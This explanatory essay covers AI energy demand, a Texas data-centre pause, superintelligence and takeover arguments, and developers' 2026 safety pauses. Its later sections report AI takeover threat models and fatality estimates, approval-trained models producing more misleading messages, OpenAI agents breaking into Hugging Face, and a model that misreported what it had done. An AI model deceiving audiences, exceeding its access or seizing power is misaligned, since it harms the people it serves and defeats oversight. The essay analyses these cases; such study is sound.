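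Total use has still gone up. Data centres consumed 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption in data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 percent. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of world demand from 1.5 percent in 2025 to about 3 percent. It expects consumption in AI-focused centres to triple by then, which works out at about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. The agency thinks shortages of chips and grid connections make much faster growth unlikely in the near term.

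The *rebound effect* occurs when people respond to an efficiency gain by using more of the service, which cancels some or all of the saving. Suppose the energy and price per task both fall tenfold. The increase in use depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If ε is constant, the number of tasks rises by a factor of 10<sup>ε</sup>, and total energy changes by a factor of 10<sup>ε−1</sup>.

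| ε | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | rises by 58% |

If energy per task falls tenfold and total consumption still rises by 50 percent, people must be running 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The IEA says major AI companies reported only a threefold rise in active users. On these rough figures, computing per user rose about fivefold, although some of that computing went into training new models.

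Much of the growth in AI's energy use may have little to do with lower prices. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Suppose people make 1,000 simple requests that each use 1 unit of energy. Then every kind of task becomes ten times more efficient, but 10 of the requests become agent tasks, each using 1,000 times as much energy as a simple request. The 990 simple requests now use 99 units and the 10 agent tasks use 1,000. The median request uses 90 percent less energy, but total use has risen about 10 percent, to 1,099 units, with the same number of requests.

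Google's median could therefore keep falling while its electricity use climbs. The efficiency gain is still real, since the same tasks would have used ten times as much electricity with the old technology. People are choosing to use the gain for more ambitious work, and may be better off for it. Whether the environment is worse off depends on where the extra power comes from and what it replaces.

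### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

AI can also cut energy use elsewhere, for example by tuning industrial processes or finding faults in a power grid before they cause an outage. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, or 3 percent of the energy that final users consume worldwide. One exajoule is about 278 TWh.

The estimate holds only if people overcome the barriers to wider adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills is their largest barrier. Access to data is another, since open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption. By contrast, data centres are already adding to electricity demand.

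Those savings have to offset more than the data centres themselves, because if AI makes economies grow faster, people will also buy more goods and travel more, which takes energy. The IEA estimates this effect at 1 to 4 percent of world energy demand in 2035. It expects the effect to be fairly small because most of the added growth would be in services and in rich countries, where energy use rises less with income.

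The table compares these amounts with the potential savings. It uses the 2030 projection for data centres and treats the IEA's percentages as shares of the same total.

| What the savings must offset | Energy | Share of the 13 EJ needed |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 3.4 EJ | 26% |
| Data centres and 1% more demand from growth | 7.8 EJ | 60% |
| Data centres and 4% more demand from growth | 20.8 EJ | 160% |

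The comparison is rough, because data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI but will probably use more energy in 2035 than in 2030. Still, it suggests that AI could plausibly save more energy than its data centres consume. AI could reduce overall energy use only if the growth effect is near the low end and industry adopts the efficient methods widely. Rebound would make a reduction even harder to achieve, because a factory that spends less on energy can lower its prices and sell more.

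The effect on the climate depends on which fuel is burned as well as how much. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the power sector's total. Burning natural gas releases roughly 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule. If all 13 EJ of savings came from burning less gas, they would avoid about 730 million tonnes, so half of the savings would be enough to offset the data centres' emissions. If the savings came from burning less coal, under a third would be enough. Neither figure accounts for emissions from faster growth.

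O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expect a much worse balance. They are post-growth researchers, who think rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth as a goal. They note that more than 80 percent of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most of these look at particular applications and ignore AI's effect on the whole economy. They argue that if AI leads to explosive growth, the increase in economic activity will probably far outweigh any gain in efficiency. For example, an economy that grows tenfold while halving its energy use per dollar of output still uses five times as much energy.

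O'Neill and colleagues' argument doesn't directly conflict with the IEA's estimate, because they assume very different amounts of growth. O'Neill and colleagues don't measure the size of AI's rebound effect. The IEA adds that energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than AI-driven growth will, at least for the modest growth it considers. With enough clean power, a larger economy could emit less even while using more energy.

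O'Neill and colleagues propose a cap on resource use as the remedy. A cap on water withdrawals, for instance, sets a minimum for the amount left in a river. Under an enforced cap, a more efficient data centre can do more computing but can't take more water. However, someone has to set the cap, and the companies it would restrict have reasons to resist it.

### The Texas pause

World totals also hide local shortages. Savings at a factory in Germany don't replenish an aquifer in Texas, and some natural goods have few substitutes for the people who depend on them.

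In 2026 Texas had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections to its grid, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for about 90 percent of this, according to a letter from Governor Greg Abbott cited by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Developers won't build all of these projects, but residents from both political parties were already fighting them over water, noise, air pollution and the reliability of the grid.

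Abbott, a Republican who had previously welcomed the industry, ordered an audit on August 3. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), no data-centre project could move forward until the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, had finished it. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October campaigners noticed some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit their forms on paper.

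On November 3 Abbott lost his re-election race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities, and the agency resumed reviewing permits. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

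By early December, 95 percent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit on December 10 and had not yet published any findings. It had also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual figures for energy, water and noise, but only six projects had shown any willingness. The state won't name projects that decline.

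A governor imposed the pause, his office ended part of it after he lost an election, and his successor has promised a new one. The pause provided temporary minimum protection and forced companies to report their water use, which the state had struggled to find out. But people who live near a project can still compare its benefits with what it will take from them only if the developer agrees to publish the numbers.

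Some of the conflict may be avoidable. The IEA says new demand can lower electricity prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs, but can raise prices where supply is tight. It suggests offering data centres a faster connection if they agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. This would use the grid's spare capacity, though it wouldn't reduce their water use.

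### Would a superintelligence spare the sunlight?

Texans can vote, and their regulators can refuse a permit. People would have no such power over an AI far more capable than any human that controlled nearly all the energy in the solar system. AI safety researchers have long argued about whether such an AI would leave Earth alone because it already had so much.

Earth needs very little of what the Sun gives off. Sunlight at distance d is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share is therefore

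πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or less than one part in two billion. Some people who favour rapid AI development conclude that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's resources.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Leaving the gap would mean giving up the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Likewise, an AI that cares nothing for anyone on Earth would lose a little energy by leaving the gap and gain nothing.

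Trade wouldn't necessarily save people either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because the work no longer paid for their hay. People could trade for the sunlight they need only if they offered the AI something that was worth more to it than the sunlight and that it couldn't get elsewhere for less. Drexler's case for cooperation has the same problem, because it relies on the weaker party's ability to resist.

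An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks companies would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, because hard problems such as curing cancer require persistence. This prediction about what developers will build is easier to dispute than his point about the $77.

Size alone does give an indifferent agent no reason to be generous, but an agent that would give up so little needs only a very slight reason. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this reply in the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post that argues, like Yudkowsky's, that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. A trillionth of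 humanity's own resources is about $100 a year in total, and humanity would readily spend more than that on protecting the environment or on helping creatures it mostly doesn't care about.

Soares answered that making an AI care even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might then replace people with a version it preferred. In Yudkowsky's example, Arnault could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times before his money ran out, but there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. A small general willingness to give therefore isn't enough, and the AI has to care about humans in particular. Christiano's side can reply that humanity isn't a random candidate for the AI's care, because humans built the AI and supplied much of what it learned from.

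An AI that cares about people might still do little to protect nature. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, mostly because it would delay the AI's industrial expansion. But keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less, and keeping them only as computer simulations might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough about human survival could choose one of these options and ignore the rest of the living world.

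The sacrifice is also small only for a patient AI. If an AI can use its resources for a billion years and values every year equally, it loses about one part in 12 billion of their value by waiting a month. If it values everything 10 percent less for each year of delay, it loses about 0.9 percent by waiting a month. That is some 19 million times the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, so a faint concern for people would no longer be enough to justify the wait.

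Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that an AI that had seized power would have a small motive to keep people alive, strong enough to stop its industrial expansion from killing them. He still expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, partly because killing them might help the AI win, and he puts the chance of extinction at around 25 percent. He calls these numbers guesses, and no experiment so far could test them.

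Both he and Christiano think that AIs' slight concern for humans may fail to protect them if the AIs are rivals. Christiano considered such rivalry the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. A delay of a few days barely changes the total resources the AIs will eventually share, but an AI that waits could lose most of its share to the others.

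## Whether competition uses up the gains

Waiting also puts companies and governments with rivals at a disadvantage. They may have to use the gains from better AI to keep up, while an owner without rivals can use them for anything, including slower and more careful testing.

In the earlier code review example, checking a change took 15 minutes whether a person had written it in an hour or an agent in 5 minutes. If costs are proportional to time, a company that reviews every change has costs 25 percent higher than a rival that reviews none when people write the code at both. When both use agents, the first company's costs are four times its rival's.

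But the review costs no more than before, and the careful company's total costs have fallen by nearly three quarters. A customer who used to think a review was worth the extra money has just as much reason to pay for it now, and can afford it more easily. Competition therefore threatens the review mainly when customers can't tell whether it happened, or when the faults it would have caught harm someone other than the customer.

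### How rivals sacrifice what they value

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes "multipolar traps," in which several parties compete for something and one finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing another value. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead of where they began, and the value is gone. In one example, fish farmers share a lake, and each can save money by not filtering waste. If they all do this, they ruin the water they depend on.

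An agent with an incomplete proxy gives up a good because the proxy leaves it out, whereas the competitors in Alexander's traps may all know what they are losing and want to keep it.

He thinks several things have held this process back. One is spare resources. When rats first reach an island full of food, a rat can spend time on things other than eating and breeding and still survive, but once the island is full, a rat that does this will starve. Physical limits also help, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves eat and sleep. Competitors often have to please people too, since shops need customers and politicians need votes. People can also coordinate, for example by passing a law that makes every fish farmer use a filter.

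Alexander expects technology to weaken these protections. Workers' need for sleep limits how hard companies can push them, but the machines that replace them won't have that limit. If companies can copy AI workers at will, the copies may multiply until they use up the spare resources, as the rats do. Better persuasion lets a company win customers without giving them what they want. Technology may also help people coordinate, as Krier hopes, but Alexander doubts that this will be enough. His remedy is a single superintelligence that shares human values and is too powerful for any rival to undercut, so the outcome would depend on getting that one system's values right.

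The argument establishes the direction of competition's effect but not its size. A competitor can keep a value as long as it can absorb the resulting losses, and AI may increase the losses competitors can absorb. As with the agent that draws on a growing budget, the outcome depends on whether rivals use up spare resources faster than new ones appear.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because the systems have needed human work and thought to function.

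In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most companies therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say this happened even under autocratic rule in South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. Ideologies also depended on people, because one that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with their community.

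Institutions couldn't easily reduce human influence, even when preserving it wasn't one of their goals, because they needed people as workers, officials and soldiers. AI that can replace people in these roles would make that influence easier to sacrifice under competition. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that hand decisions to AI. People may also stop learning skills that AI seems likely to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. People can't easily use one institution to correct another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. Making each AI obedient wouldn't be enough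 to prevent this, since an AI that does exactly what its company wants may add to the competitive pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. For example, suppose people receive 99 percent of all income and AI-run companies that no human owns receive the other 1 percent. People's income grows by 2 percent a year and the companies' income by 10 percent. After a century, people are seven times richer but receive only 5 percent of all income. They can buy more of anything the economy can produce in larger quantities. But the amount of land is fixed, and if both groups spend the same share of their income on it, people's share of the land falls from 99 percent to 5 percent.

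The result would be different if people owned the companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could let people benefit from the growth. But people's claims would then depend on laws upheld by governments that no longer needed those people. Rich countries already support many people who don't work, such as pensioners, so legal protection can outlast economic usefulness. Those countries still depend on the work of other citizens, though, and no society has yet managed without human labour, so there has been no direct test of whether the protection would last without it.

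*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. But if millions of people lose their incomes, they may vote for restrictions or bring down governments, and either could slow AI development long before machines had replaced everyone. Such scenarios are more convincing if people stay comfortable as they lose influence, because they will then have less reason to resist.

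### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what language models learn when developers train them to win approval. Two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and another AI model, playing 20 people with different backgrounds, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

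They compared each trained model with its original version, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean training made no difference. Another AI model checked the messages for misleading claims. The table shows the results of the second method.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
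| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models won more often in all six cases and misled more often in five, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric.

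The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the sales figure is a win rate 6.3 points above 50 percent. The method that achieved that win rate raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. Some large percentage increases also start from low levels. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent.

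Deception can explain little of the success in sales. Llama gained about 59 extra wins per 1,000 comparisons, but only about 3 more pitches per 1,000 were misleading. Even if each of those turned a loss into a win, a seller could remove them and keep nearly all the benefit. For Qwen's posts, the added disinformation could account for at most 31 of the 75 extra wins per 1,000. Unless the checks missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, much of this harm seems to come from carelessness that companies could prevent at little expense. They may still not bother, because the public bears most of the harm.

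The harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts fell slightly.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion seems to carry over to real people. But those participants didn't buy anything. A real customer can return a product that isn't what the seller promised and warn others, which would punish some of the deception that the simulation rewarded. The experiment also had no rival companies, and a monopolist could train a model for approval in the same way. The results show what competition for an audience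 might reward, but not whether honest sellers would go out of business.

### What can protect slack from rivals

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. A little generosity can make a large difference if people use it to support a rule that binds everyone. It achieves less if each competitor has to accept a disadvantage alone, because the generous ones may be forced out of the market.

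Laws can keep honest sellers from losing to liars. El and Zou note that US law already prohibits deceptive selling. If a lie earns a seller $1,000 and regulators catch one lie in fifty, a fine of more than $50,000 makes lying unprofitable. Suppliers can impose rules too. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of the company's models on election material, but it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

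Reputation may also spread good practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages others to race too.

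A monopoly doesn't have to match a rival's cuts, so it can be careful. But nothing forces it to spend its profits on safety, and its customers can't leave. Regulation can create a similar problem. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of following the rules and small ones can't. If so, the rules might give the surviving companies more room for caution and more power over everyone else.

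### What developers gave up in 2026

AI developers' behaviour in 2026 provides evidence for both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Alexander's argument predicts, since a lead is a form of slack.

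In July, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says competition puts intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development together. Yet developers held back several models and training runs that year without any law requiring it.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
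|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model, from February | About four months |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release, in summer | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, in summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks planned |

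OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, links the pause to safety risks that OpenAI had found in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The September pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified its fixes. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to prevent such incidents, so these short pauses are weak evidence that it would sacrifice much for other people's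 safety.

OpenAI gave up capability more clearly when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, says the tests it failed included tests of honesty. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the model was better than its predecessors at complex tasks done without human help, but it was worse at keeping to what users intended and didn't always report honestly what it had done. OpenAI gave up less than the cancellation suggests, because customers have reason to avoid such a model, OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base, and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

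Holding back Mythos was probably the largest sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said Anthropic had earlier delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe.

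The delay that began in November is harder to assess. Amodei announced it on November 30, in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than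 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It also notes that the company released new models on September 22 and November 9. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

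Developers therefore gave up some capability for safety in 2026, usually for between 11 days and about four months. Only the Mythos delay clearly used up much of a competitive lead, and the evidence for that is mainly Amodei's own account. Caution didn't drive Anthropic out of the market, since the company raised $81.3 billion in a share offering in November. But a company that can raise that much money can absorb delays more easily, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a struggling competitor would do.

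The developers also coordinated informally to some extent. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that they seemed to be slowing down without any formal agreement. In September, the four largest all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Google, one of the companies that had backed the idea, still released stronger models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

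Amodei no longer relies on voluntary restraint. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and he wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may partly reflect how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, though. If each new model brought a 90-day delay, two models could set US developers back by up to six months, erasing a six-month lead. The actual setback would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become.

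Congress had passed no such law by the start of December. The main US agreement is a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027. Neither commitment requires anyone to slow down. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If rivals keep training in the meantime, a long extension would test its restraint more than anything it did in 2026.
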